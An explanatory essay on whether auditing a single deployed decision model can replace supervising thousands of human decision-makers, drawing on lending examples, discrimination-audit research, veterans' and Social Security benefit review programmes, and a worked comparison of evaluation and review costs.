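# Does auditing one deployed model replace supervising thousands of human decision-makers?

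## What does the comparison between one model and many people involve?

Banks, employers and public agencies make very large numbers of decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, whom to interview and how much benefit to pay. People long made these decisions file by file, and their employers set up ways to supervise them. In some fields, computers have since taken over much of the work. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this change in the Dutch student grant system. Officials there once had wide freedom to judge who was gifted and poor enough for a scholarship. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Line managers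 kept some control by signing off decisions. Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters, and gradually took over more of the assessment.

A manager can question an official about the sewing. Checking a computer system takes other methods, which some people expect to be much cheaper.

### The claim and its counterweight

The basic claim is that an organisation can evaluate one model once and spread the cost over all the model's decisions, while the cost of supervising people grows with the number of people.

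In a hypothetical example, a lender employs 1,000 underwriters to approve or refuse loan applications. Each decides 1,000 applications a year, for a total of 1 million decisions. The underwriters get 5% of these wrong, or 50,000 a year. The lender is considering a model that would get 4% wrong, or 40,000 a year.

If examining the model costs *F*, the cost per decision is *F* divided by the number of decisions, so it halves when the business doubles to 2 million applications. If supervising one underwriter costs *s* a year, the cost per decision is *s*/1,000. This stays the same as the business grows, because twice the applications need twice the underwriters and twice the supervision. In practice, a model needs a new examination when it changes, and supervising people has some fixed costs, such as writing the manual.

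In a related argument about law, *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) holds that rules typically cost more to create than standards do, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. A speed limit is a rule because its content is settled in advance, whereas "drive with reasonable care" is a standard because someone has to work out what it requires in each case. A model is like a rule in that much of the effort comes before the first case. It also shares the weakness of rules, because if it fits some group of cases badly, it fits them badly every time.

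That weakness counts against the claim. Suppose one applicant in fifty is a seasonal worker, and one underwriter mistakes the off-season for unemployment and refuses them all. That underwriter would wrongly refuse about 20 people a year. If the model made the same mistake, it would wrongly refuse about 20,000, which would be half of all its errors, even though its overall error rate would still be lower than the underwriters'. Correcting the model once would then fix all later cases, which is part of the case for auditing models. Having 1,000 separate underwriters protects the lender less when their mistakes are correlated, so underwriters who all learned from one bad manual offer less protection than their number suggests.

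### Audit, evaluation, monitoring and supervision

Writers on AI use these words loosely, and the comparison comes out differently depending on which activity they mean.

| Activity | What it involves | When | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Running a system on test cases and scoring the results | Usually before release, and again after changes | Engineers run the model on past applications and count the errors |
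| Audit | A structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its builder | At a given time | An outside firm repeats the tests, inspects data and documents, and compares approval rates between groups |
| Monitoring | Checking a system's inputs, decisions and outcomes during use | Continuously or at intervals | Staff watch for shifts in approvals and arrears |
| Supervision | Checking, correcting, training and holding to account those who decide | Throughout | Team leaders reread files, reverse bad decisions and coach underwriters |

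An evaluation is thus one part of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, and an audit as a systematic assessment that may do both. Its proposal covers the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It leaves out companies that only deploy models built by others, and the lender would be one of these. The deployed model that decides the lender's applications is a particular version with its own instructions, tools, approval thresholds and data feeds. Even an excellent audit of the developer could miss a threshold that the lender set wrongly. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and call for deployment-level assessments alongside the audits they propose.

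*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" quite differently, to mean an expert's review of a single AI decision. The paper's algorithms choose which decisions to send to the expert, so that no more than a chosen share of the errors escapes review. This is closer to quality review, in which a second reader re-examines a sample of human decisions. Review of this kind takes more expert time as the number of decisions grows, so anyone who calls it an audit can't also count it as a fixed cost.

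Monitoring picks up where testing stops. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, define it as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, after a system goes into at least partial operation. They give two main reasons why evaluation before release is not enough: it mostly happens in controlled settings, and AI systems can respond differently to the same input. They sort monitoring into six categories:

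- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent?)
- human factors, such as transparency to the people involved
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts on people

Rao and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, and their second reason is weaker for a conventional credit scorecard, which returns the same score for the same inputs. Changes in who applies for credit affect both kinds of system.

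AI agents carry out tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise them while they run, because nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions in advance. The more a lender's model acts like an agent, for example by requesting documents or negotiating terms, the less of its behavior a single examination can cover.

### What supervision does for people

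The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the pay grades of federal supervisors partly by the authority they hold. OPM's *General Schedule Supervisory Guide* (1998) lists ten basic responsibilities. Supervisors plan work, assign it, evaluate performance, advise and instruct, interview candidates, hear complaints, issue warnings and reprimands, arrange training, look for ways to raise output or quality, and develop performance standards. More senior supervisors may also recommend awards and bonuses. The guide is meant for grading jobs and doesn't measure how well supervision works, but it shows that inspection is a small part of a supervisor's job. An auditor evaluates performance and perhaps suggests improvements, but doesn't do the other work on the list.

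For the comparison with a model, five jobs matter most: finding errors, correcting cases, training, motivating and assigning responsibility.

An audit is best at finding errors. If reviewers reread 2,000 of the model's decisions, they can expect to find about 80 wrong ones and so estimate the error rate. But correcting those 80 would still leave some 39,920 applicants with the wrong decision. Sampling the underwriters' work has the same limit, which is why organisations have added other ways to catch individual mistakes. Bovens and Zouridis list several from continental Europe: a superior's signature, a lawyer's review before the decision goes out, an objection procedure afterwards (mandatory in the Netherlands) and appeal to a court. An organisation can keep all of these checks when a model makes the decisions, but an audit doesn't provide any of them.

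Training changes one underwriter at a time. When developers change a model, every later decision may change, for better or worse, and the lender then has a new deployed model that the old audit didn't cover. The lender also has much less need to manage motivation, since bonuses don't affect a model, but this saving comes from using a model rather than from auditing it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a model makes the decisions, because a manager can reprimand an underwriter but reprimanding a model is meaningless. Bovens and Zouridis found that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors in the most automated Dutch agencies, and asked who would control their discretion. The lender would likewise have fewer people to hold to account, each with influence over far more decisions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that the labour of verification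 moves rather than disappears. Somebody has to set the limits of the system's authority beforehand, make sure that it keeps evidence while it runs, validate and repair the results, and give people a way to dispute them. The argument is about agents, and how much of the labour moves rather than disappears will vary by use.

### Three situations

Discussions of AI decision-making often run together three arrangements in which both the savings and the dangers differ.

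In the simplest case, one organisation replaces its own staff with one model. This is the invented lender's plan, and it corresponds to what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy. The lender saves on supervision, but any fault in the model applies to all its applicants. Other lenders still decide in their own way, so someone this lender wrongly refuses can try elsewhere.

A person refused by one organisation has less chance of being accepted by another when many organisations buy the same model, a condition known as algorithmic monoculture. The economic case for auditing is strongest here. Brundage and colleagues point out that businesses and agencies could rely on a shared independent assessment instead of each attempting their own, which would most help those with little expertise. But if every lender in a town uses the same model, the seasonal worker may be refused by all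 of them, which researchers call systemic rejection. Each lender also adds its own thresholds and data, so the shared audit covers only the part they have in common.

In the third arrangement, people make the decisions with a model's recommendation in front of them. An early form is Bovens and Zouridis's "screen-level" bureaucracy, where officials work through fixed templates and digital decision trees. The lender still employs its 1,000 underwriters and their supervisors. If the underwriters follow the recommendation in nine cases out of ten, a fault in the model can still affect up to 900,000 decisions. Evaluating the model alone doesn't give the combined error rate of the model and the underwriters, because underwriters may overrule good recommendations and accept bad ones. According to economic work from 2020 cited in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), workers who know that the AI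 will usually decide have less incentive to look for relevant information and "fall asleep at the wheel", which is one reason to expect underwriters to accept bad recommendations. This arrangement may therefore combine the cost of employing many people with the shared errors of one model, though the severity of the problem depends on how often the underwriters examine the cases themselves.

### What counts as a wrong decision

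The invented lender's 5% and 4% are assumed to be true error rates. A real lender would struggle to obtain either, partly because "wrong" has several meanings in lending.

A lending decision can be wrong in three senses. It may break the lender's own policy, which a second reader can usually determine from the file. It may turn out badly, because an approved borrower defaults or a rejected applicant would have repaid. Or it may rest on an unlawful or unfair ground, whatever happens to the loan. A decision is often wrong in one sense but not another. An underwriter who follows a foolish policy exactly has complied with it, but the decision may still turn out badly. A sound decision can also end in default. A lender that approves 100 people who each have a 5% chance of defaulting should expect about five defaults without having made any mistake. To compare people with a model, the lender has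 to judge both by the same sense of "wrong", and preferably on the same applicants.

If the meaning involves repayment, the evidence is usually incomplete, because the lender only sees whether the people it accepted repay. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles 390,644 applications from 2012 in the public files of LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued loans for 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277 applications (86%), so nobody observed whether those applicants would have repaid.

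A lender can learn how the applicants it normally refuses would repay by lending to people at random. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of delinquency, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way. The experiment was expensive because about 1,300 of its loans went bad.

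Without such an experiment, testing on accepted applicants makes a model look better than it is, because an earlier screening has already removed many of the hard cases. In a simulation where Kozodoi and colleagues knew every outcome, a test on accepted applicants suggested that 1.4% of the loans their scorecard approved would go bad. On applicants representative of everyone who applied, the figure was about 21%. They also tried a partial remedy, which gives refused applicants provisional outcomes drawn from prior estimates of their risk and averages over many draws. On Monedo's data, it cut the typical error in estimating the scorecard's ranking accuracy (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.12 to 0.01. The remedy depends on having reasonable prior estimates.

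The lender's records include repayment only for applicants its underwriters approved. Underwriters never learn what became of the people they refused, so the missing outcomes affect both sides of the comparison, though not equally. When the model would approve someone the underwriters refused, there is no repayment to score, and those disagreements are the cases that would show which of the two is better.

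Statistical methods can only partly make up for the missing repayment records of refused applicants. One method uses a "shadow variable", which is related to repayment but did not directly affect whom the lender accepted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome such as default, if this relation is too weak for the sample size, the data cannot put bounds on how strongly acceptance depended on repayment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only if the applicant is accepted. On one view, a loan that nobody made has no repayment record, even in principle, so for some refused applicants there may be nothing to recover. A lender can still compare approval rates between groups, since it knows all its own decisions. It is harder to tell whether creditworthy applicants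 in each group had the same chance of approval, because that depends on the missing repayment outcomes.

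## Why might one model be easier to check than thousands of people?

A lender may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but it can still ask why it refused her. It has to rely on the underwriter's own account if a person made the decision. With a model, the lender can change one detail in the application, run it again and see whether the answer changes.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) bases its case for auditing on this difference. The paper covers US discrimination law and screening decisions, in which someone picks people from a pool of candidates for a job, a loan or a college place. Most of its argument applies equally to plain mistakes, such as treating a seasonal worker as unemployed.

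### What people can't explain and builders must specify

Discrimination cases often depend on what rule the decision-maker used, and why. Kleinberg and colleagues think that people often can't answer accurately even when they want to. They cite experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley, whose subjects were less likely to help a stranger when other people were nearby. However the researchers asked, the subjects insisted that the bystanders had made no difference. A hiring manager who says he picked the applicants who seemed like "good workers" may also be sincere without revealing how he chose. Statistics can't always settle the question either. If a firm hired ten people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might have mattered, there are too few cases to tell whether it treated similar applicants alike.

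People who build a model have to be more explicit about what they want than people who make the decisions themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that are often treated as one. The "screener" takes an applicant's details and returns a score, while the "trainer" produces the screener from past data. Before running the trainer, somebody has to choose an outcome to predict, a list of possible inputs and a training procedure, including the past cases to learn from. A police chief can look for "good officers", but someone building a model has to decide whether that means officers who make many arrests or officers who get on well with the neighborhood, and the choice affects who gets hired. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues show that any discrimination in the screener can be divided among these three choices. Any remaining disparity comes from differences between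 groups that existed before the firm made its decision.

These choices also leave evidence. Suppose a firm trains its model to predict punctual attendance, knowing that this will count against women, and tells a court that it values attendance most. Years of performance reviews and promotions may show that it never cared much about attendance, which would give the plaintiff strong evidence that the firm intended to discriminate.

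An auditor can do all this without understanding the model's inner workings. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that, in general, nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. The auditor has to run it, but with access can do so as often as necessary.

### Questioning a model

The simplest way to check a model is to submit the same application twice. If a conventional scorecard gives a different answer, someone has changed the model or its data. A generative model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed, so the auditor can run the application a hundred times and count how often each answer appears. This test is harder to run on a human underwriter, who may remember the file the second time and whose employer would not pay for a hundred readings.

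The auditor can also change one attribute of an applicant and see whether the model's decision changes. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of testing whether an applicant who dropped out of high school would have ranked high enough for a job offer if she had a diploma. At the invented lender, the auditor could spread a refused seasonal worker's yearly income over twelve months instead of eight. If the model then approves the application, the auditor has found the fault. An underwriter asked whether the same change would have altered their decision could only guess.

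Running the model on a large set of past applications shows how common the fault is. Half of the invented model's errors, 20,000 a year, were wrongful refusals of seasonal workers. A random sample of 2,000 decisions would therefore contain about 80 errors, about 40 of them of that kind, and a reviewer could hardly miss the pattern. If a single underwriter had the same habit and wrongly refused 20 people a year, a sample of that size would have only about a 4% chance of including one of those refusals. The model's fault affects a thousand times as many people, but it is far easier to find if someone checks for it.

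With a sample of 2,000 files, the lender could measure the underwriters' average error rate to within roughly one percentage point, about as precisely as the model's. But if the average across 1,000 underwriters is 5%, the lender still doesn't know which of them make the errors or why. To find that out, it needs a separate sample for each person.

An outsider who has the training data can also rebuild the model. If an independent team uses the same outcome, inputs and data and gets much better predictions, the original builders either did poor work or tampered with the result. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest running the trainer on simulated data with a known answer, such as data in which black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting model still hires white applicants at far higher rates, the auditor has reason to suspect that the builders hid something in the trainer.

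A model can also help to estimate the tradeoffs of a change. Suppose an employer's model gives lower scores to security guards with more than 30 years' experience, which hurts older applicants. The employer can calculate how much predicted job performance it would lose by reducing that effect slightly, by half or completely. US courts ask about "business necessity" when a practice harms one group more than others, and these figures would make the employer's justification easier to test.

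The lender's developers can then correct the treatment of seasonal income, rerun the 20,000 refused applications and reopen those that now pass. If the fault were instead in a manual that all the underwriters used, the lender would have to rewrite the manual, retrain 1,000 people, check whether each had learned the change and pay someone to reread the old files.

### When changing one attribute is not enough

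The test of changing one attribute can miss discrimination. Many models never receive an applicant's race, so changing it can't alter the result, but they may still rely on something that tracks race, such as a postcode. Kleinberg and colleagues point this out, and add that leaving out race or sex can make matters worse. They imagine a firm whose managers rate men fairly but give all women the lowest score. If a model receives data on sex, it may learn to ignore the women's ratings. Without that data, it has to treat the ratings as equally meaningful for everyone.

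Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test that doesn't depend on whether the decision-maker considered race. An analyst uses all the available information to estimate the outcome that should matter, such as a borrower's expected repayment, and then compares decisions about people from different groups with the same estimate. Risk doesn't justify any gap that remains, whatever the decision-maker intended.

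They tried this on human decisions: 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. When an analyst adjusts for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk, which is the usual method, the gap shrinks to 3 or 4 percentage points. But one of the recorded items was "furtive movements", which correlated with race and were poor predictors of weapons, so adjusting for it hides part of the disparity. Jung and colleagues estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon from the stops in 2008 and 2009, and compared people with equal chances in the later stops. The gap was then about 15 points. It stayed large even when they allowed their risk estimates to be off by an average of half the base rate. (Frisks turned up a weapon 1.7% of the time.)

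This result limits the case for auditability in two ways. First, a model can pass the one-attribute test and still treat groups unequally without justification, so an auditor needs outcome data as well as access to the model. Second, the study shows that outsiders can examine a large body of human decisions when the people making them leave good records. New York officers had to fill in a standard form after every stop. Some of the apparent advantage of models may therefore come from record-keeping, which an employer could also require of its staff. Jung and colleagues still faced the same problem lenders have with refused applicants, because nobody knew whether the people officers didn't frisk were carrying weapons.

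### A résumé experiment and a health-care algorithm

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, had also worked on a study of biased people and a study of a biased algorithm. He compares the two studies in a 2019 New York Times column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*.

In the study of people, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand tested employers in Boston and Chicago. They created many fictitious résumés and gave a randomly chosen half of them distinctively black names. They collected job advertisements every day, faxed in applications, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call. They spent months on this before they had any data to analyze. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks.

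Health systems used the algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care, and it had affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Mullainathan, Ziad Obermeyer and two co-authors found that it rated black patients as lower-risk than equally sick white patients. Its builders had measured sickness by health-care spending because those data were easy to get. American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm understated their needs. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who received extra help. Mullainathan describes the work as technical and rote. The researchers ran the algorithm on patient data hundreds of thousands of times and mapped the differences in its results by race.

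The repairs differed even more. The résumé experiment revealed discrimination on average but didn't show that any particular firm was at fault, and training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would fix the algorithm. The researchers also offered health systems free help to build an unbiased replacement, and many accepted.

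The comparison is persuasive about how much work it takes to find a bias, though it rests on one example of each kind. The health-care case also illustrates Kleinberg and colleagues' point about the choice of outcome. A test that changed only the patient's race might well have missed the bias, because it entered through spending. The researchers had to compare risk scores with a separate measure of how sick patients were. Although the fault was easy to find once someone looked, the algorithm was already in wide use by the time the researchers published. The repair wasn't quite a single event either, because each health system had to adopt a corrected version.

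People working on AI safety made a similar argument about incentives in an early discussion of whether organisations made of AI systems could grow larger than human ones. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when an organisation delegates work to someone whose aims differ from its own. For example, an underwriter on a bonus for speed may skim the difficult files. The manager can work out what is going wrong and adjust the bonus, but has to repeat the diagnosis for roughly every person who fills the job, because the next underwriter may be careless in some other way. A single AI system should behave more consistently than one person, and much more consistently than a series of people, so the organisation could diagnose the problem once and design around it. One reply was that the harder part with people is correction, because managers often know quite well what is wrong but can't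 find an incentive that fixes it. On that view, the main advantage of an AI system is that its faults are easier to repair, and repair is also where Mullainathan's two studies differ most. The argument assumes that an AI system behaves in use as it did during the diagnosis.

### How well does supervision of people work?

The appeal of auditing a model depends partly on how poorly supervising people works. Two US benefit agencies have reviewed human decisions on a large scale, with very different results.

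The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute the government's decision on their benefits. Historically, some 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme in which full-time staff attorneys reread a random 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Random selection made the programme a natural experiment. Reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect, so any later difference between them would show the effect of review.

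In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. They found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court above, or on how often that court sent cases back (a "remand"). An earlier version of the paper gives the same result for appeals and reversals. The estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect.

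They attribute this to the Board's use of one programme for two conflicting purposes, correcting errors and calculating the accuracy rate that it reported to Congress. Every error that a reviewer recorded lowered that rate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way and reported accuracy of 91–95% for more than a decade. David Ames, a co-author who had been chief of the review office, thought that the Board was wasting some of its best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number". In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the programme served to placate Congress with the appearance of accuracy. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the programme gave the Board no incentive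 to improve.

This is strong evidence about one badly designed programme, but weaker evidence about supervision in general. The experiment compares cases that reviewers read with cases that they didn't. If judges wrote every opinion more carefully because reviewers might read it, both groups would have improved and the comparison wouldn't show the improvement. The conflict of interest can also arise in model audits. A company that sets the pass mark for an audit of its own model, and advertises the result, has much the same reason to define errors leniently.

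Later evidence suggests that the Board was slow to change. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that reviewers were sampling about 300 draft decisions a month and looking only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". Judges could ignore the feedback, and the Board didn't track whether they corrected anything. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. According to the follow-up notes on GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024. Judges now have ten days to say whether they will make a correction, and by July 2025 officials reported that most did.

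The Board's sample also shows why individuals are hard to measure. Three hundred decisions a month are enough to estimate the whole Board's accuracy fairly well, but they include only about 40 a year from each of 90 judges. At an error rate of 8%, close to the Board's figure for newer cases in fiscal 2022, a typical judge would have about three errors in the sample but could easily have one or six by luck, so a supervisor couldn't use it to tell a good judge from a poor one.

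The Social Security Administration's reviews are far more extensive. State agencies make the initial decisions on federal disability benefits, and the law requires the Administration to review at least half of the approvals before payment begins. The Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* covers fiscal 2024, when reviewers examined 265,611 approvals in the main disability insurance programme, or 51.1% of the total. They returned 11,656 of these (4.4%) for correction and expected 4,652 (1.8%) to become refusals. The Administration expected 2,477 (0.9%) to remain refusals after appeals.

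As with lending, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. The report gives an accuracy of 98.3% for favorable decisions in this programme, which matches the share of those decisions whose outcome would stand. If every file that reviewers sent back counted as an error, accuracy would be about 95.6%.

The direct cost of all 358,171 reviews that year, including those in a smaller programme for people with low incomes, was about $60 million. That is about $167 per review, or $207 including the appeals that followed. Since reviewers expected to change only about 5,700 decisions, each change cost roughly $10,500 before appeals. The Social Security Administration still considers this good value, estimating that the reviews will save federal programmes $919 million over the lifetimes of the people concerned, about $12 for every dollar of total cost.

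So human review can find errors and save more than it costs, at least when reviewers can send a decision back before it takes effect. But the savings figure is the agency's own estimate, and there is no randomly chosen group of unreviewed decisions to check it against. The reviews also cover only approvals, so they don't help a disabled person whom a state agency wrongly refused. And because the law requires review of a fixed percentage of approvals, the cost rises with the caseload. At $167 a file, rereading half of the invented lender's million applications would cost about $84 million a year. The lender might pay much less, because a loan application is probably much quicker to read than a disability claim.

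### Disagreement between human decision-makers

The two agencies' figures mostly concern whether a decision was wrong, rather than whether two people would decide the same case the same way. If they wouldn't, an applicant's result depends partly on who decides the case, and checking one person's decisions reveals little about the next person's.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has accepted for decades that equally competent adjudicators can review the same evidence and reach different decisions. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reported that the department acknowledged this, and criticised it for not measuring how often it happened. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Board of Veterans' Appeals study consistency between its judges. The Board refused, arguing that judges must be independent and that the law will and should apply differently to different facts. GAO replied that a study wouldn't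 force judges to agree and might reveal common misunderstandings of the law. The recommendation was still open in March 2025.

The quality review experiment provides the closest thing to a measurement. According to Stanford News, nearly three-quarters of the decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error still came back to the Board when veterans appealed them. On its face, that is a very large disagreement between the Board's best attorneys and the appeals process above them.

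This figure is easy to overinterpret because it covers only appealed decisions, and veterans presumably appeal when they have good grounds. The Board told GAO that veterans leave more than 92% of its decisions unchallenged. If about 8% of the decisions that reviewers passed were appealed and three-quarters of those came back, then about 6% of all the decisions they passed came back. The reviewers and the court also applied different standards. The reviewers looked for undebatable errors, while many remands happen because the Board didn't explain its reasons adequately, often by agreement between the parties and without a judge deciding the point. Curda found that more than 80% of appealed decisions came back, in whole or in part, in fiscal 2019 to 2022, but the Board counted only one or two dozen outright reversals a year among 7,000–9,000 appeals. A much better measurement would be to give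 identical files to several judges who don't know each other's decisions.

An agency can still learn something about consistency from its ordinary records. Curda says Social Security used "heat maps" of its appeals judges' decisions to see whether an error was common to all the judges or specific to one. Since 2011 it has also given judges a tool called "How MI Doing?", which lets them compare themselves with their office, region and the country, read why others sent back their past decisions, and take related training. These methods are closer to auditing a model than to having a supervisor reread files, but many judges must still each change their own habits.

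A lender could do the equivalent study on a model in an afternoon by running the same files through it again. The lender would learn how consistent the model's decisions are, but not whether they are right.

### Records, access and legal powers

Kleinberg and colleagues' case holds only if firms store the training data and all the other components of the algorithm, and make them available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is among people. Sunstein (2020), summarising a later paper on the same theme, also says the benefits depend on "the right changes to legal and regulatory systems". Mullainathan writes in his column that algorithms can reduce discrimination under proper regulation, "which we do not currently have". He calls for a well-funded agency with highly trained auditors, and points to financial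 markets, where firms preserve and report extensive records without revealing their commercial secrets.

Sometimes the records needed for an audit don't exist. The argument applies to systems whose trainer, screener and data are fixed and stored. In web search and online advertising, new data arrive constantly and the system keeps retraining, so nobody may be able to reconstruct the version that made a particular decision. A law could require companies to keep more records. Kleinberg and colleagues admit this could be expensive, but note that after the 2008 financial crisis the Dodd-Frank Act required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

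Elsewhere the records exist but the organisation using the model can't see them. Government agencies often lack the staff to build their own systems, so they buy them from companies that want to keep the details secret. Once an agency depends on a system, the seller can charge a high price for updates, and an agency short of money may keep using a model trained on old data. The legal scholars Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions". This weakens the claim that a fault in a model needs only one repair. The repair may be easy for whoever controls the model, but the lender that finds the fault may be only a customer, and the applicant it harms has even less power to demand a change.

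The argument also applies best to one kind of model. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about systems that a firm trains to predict a stated outcome, and they say other kinds need separate analysis. Suppose the lender gives each application to a general-purpose language model with written instructions. An auditor can still rerun cases, change attributes and count the results. But the lender didn't choose the training data, most of which had nothing to do with loans, so the auditor can't realistically rebuild the model to check for tampering. The lender also doesn't have to name an outcome and can just ask for "reliable borrowers", which is about as vague as a manager's "good workers". Jung and colleagues have a similar worry about generative AI in employment decisions, where a system may favor vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit" and disadvantage some groups without ever using group membership.

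## What does evaluating an AI system cost per decision?

An auditor can rerun a model's decisions as many times as the budget allows. Each run costs almost nothing for a conventional credit scorecard, but can cost several dollars for an AI agent that works through each case in many steps. Whether a model is cheaper to check than people depends on how often the lender has to repeat the evaluation and how many decisions the cost is spread over.

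### The formula

Over a year, the cost of checking a model is roughly:

cost per decision = (cost of one full evaluation × versions × configurations × repeats) ÷ decisions + share of live decisions reviewed × cost per review

A full evaluation tests one version of the system once, and consists of collecting cases, establishing the right answers, running the system, scoring the results and writing them up.

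The lender doesn't always control when a new version of the deployed model appears. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers swap a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without telling customers.

Configurations are different set-ups in use at the same time. A lender that offers credit cards, car loans and mortgages may run the same model with three sets of instructions. Repeats are extra runs of the same tests, which a lender needs if the model's answers vary from one run to the next, though a scorecard needs only one run.

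As the lender grows, it spreads the evaluation cost over more decisions, but it often needs more configurations too, for example when it moves into a second country with different lending laws. Live review costs the same per decision at any volume if the lender reviews a fixed share of files. Reviewing a fixed number instead would lower the cost per decision as volume grows and still measure the error rate well, but reviewers would correct a shrinking share of the mistakes.

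### The lender's bill

If second readers review 5% of the underwriters' decisions at $40 a file, the cost averages $2 across all decisions, or $2 million a year for the lender's million applications.

Suppose the lender uses the model and releases four versions a year. Evaluating each version once, in one configuration, costs $100,000, so the evaluations cost $400,000 a year, or $0.40 per decision. Reviewing 1% of live decisions at $40 each adds $0.40 per decision. The total is $0.80 per decision, a saving of $1.2 million a year.

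| Decisions a year | Evaluation, per decision | Live review, per decision | Total for the model | Quality review of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $40.40 | $2.00 |
| 250,000 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 million | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| 10 million | $0.04 | $0.40 | $0.44 | $2.00 |

The whole saving comes from reviewing fewer live decisions. If reviewers also read 5% of the model's decisions, the model would cost $2.40 per decision, compared with $2.00 for the underwriters, and it would cost more than they do at any volume. The argument for reading only 1% is that reviewers are studying one decision-maker instead of 1,000. Reading 5% of the underwriters' decisions yields 50 files per underwriter, while reading 1% of the model's yields 10,000 files on the model.

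That argument works for measuring error rates and finding common faults, but not for correcting individual cases. Reviewers who caught every mistake in the cases they reviewed would correct about 2,500 of the underwriters' 50,000 errors and about 400 of the model's 40,000. The model would still leave fewer people with a wrong decision, because it made fewer errors to begin with.

A price of $40 is probably too low for rereading a mortgage file. MetaSource, which sells mortgage quality control, estimates that a trained auditor can check four loans a day. It says a lender checking 400 a month needs four auditors, two support staff, a manager and someone to audit the auditors. If each of those eight people costs $100,000 a year, a review costs about $167, the same as the Social Security Administration pays to review a disability decision. MetaSource wants lenders to outsource this work, so it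 has a reason to make the in-house version look expensive. A small consumer loan should also take much less time to check than a mortgage.

Lenders that outsource loan reviews still have to check the reviewers' work. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, which sets conditions for lenders that sell their mortgages to the US housing finance company, requires a lender to recheck at least 10% of the post-closing sample its outside reviewer handled, including loans in which the reviewer found no defects. If a recheck costs as much as a review, rechecking 10% raises the cost per reviewed loan from $40 to $44.

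A higher price per review favors the model, because the lender reviews fewer of the model's decisions than of the underwriters'. At $167 a file, quality review of the underwriters would cost $8.35 per decision, and checking the model would cost $2.07.

The $2.00 for people also covers only quality review, a small part of supervision. If the lender employs one team leader at $100,000 for every 20 underwriters, team leaders add $5.00 per decision. The lender would save most of that by no longer employing underwriters, whether or not anybody audited the model.

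### What published evaluations cost

The most detailed public cost figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Kapoor, Stroebl and their co-authors tested agents built on 9 models with 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They made 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, for about $40,000. The average was less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely. They left out one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it alone to cost about $20,000.

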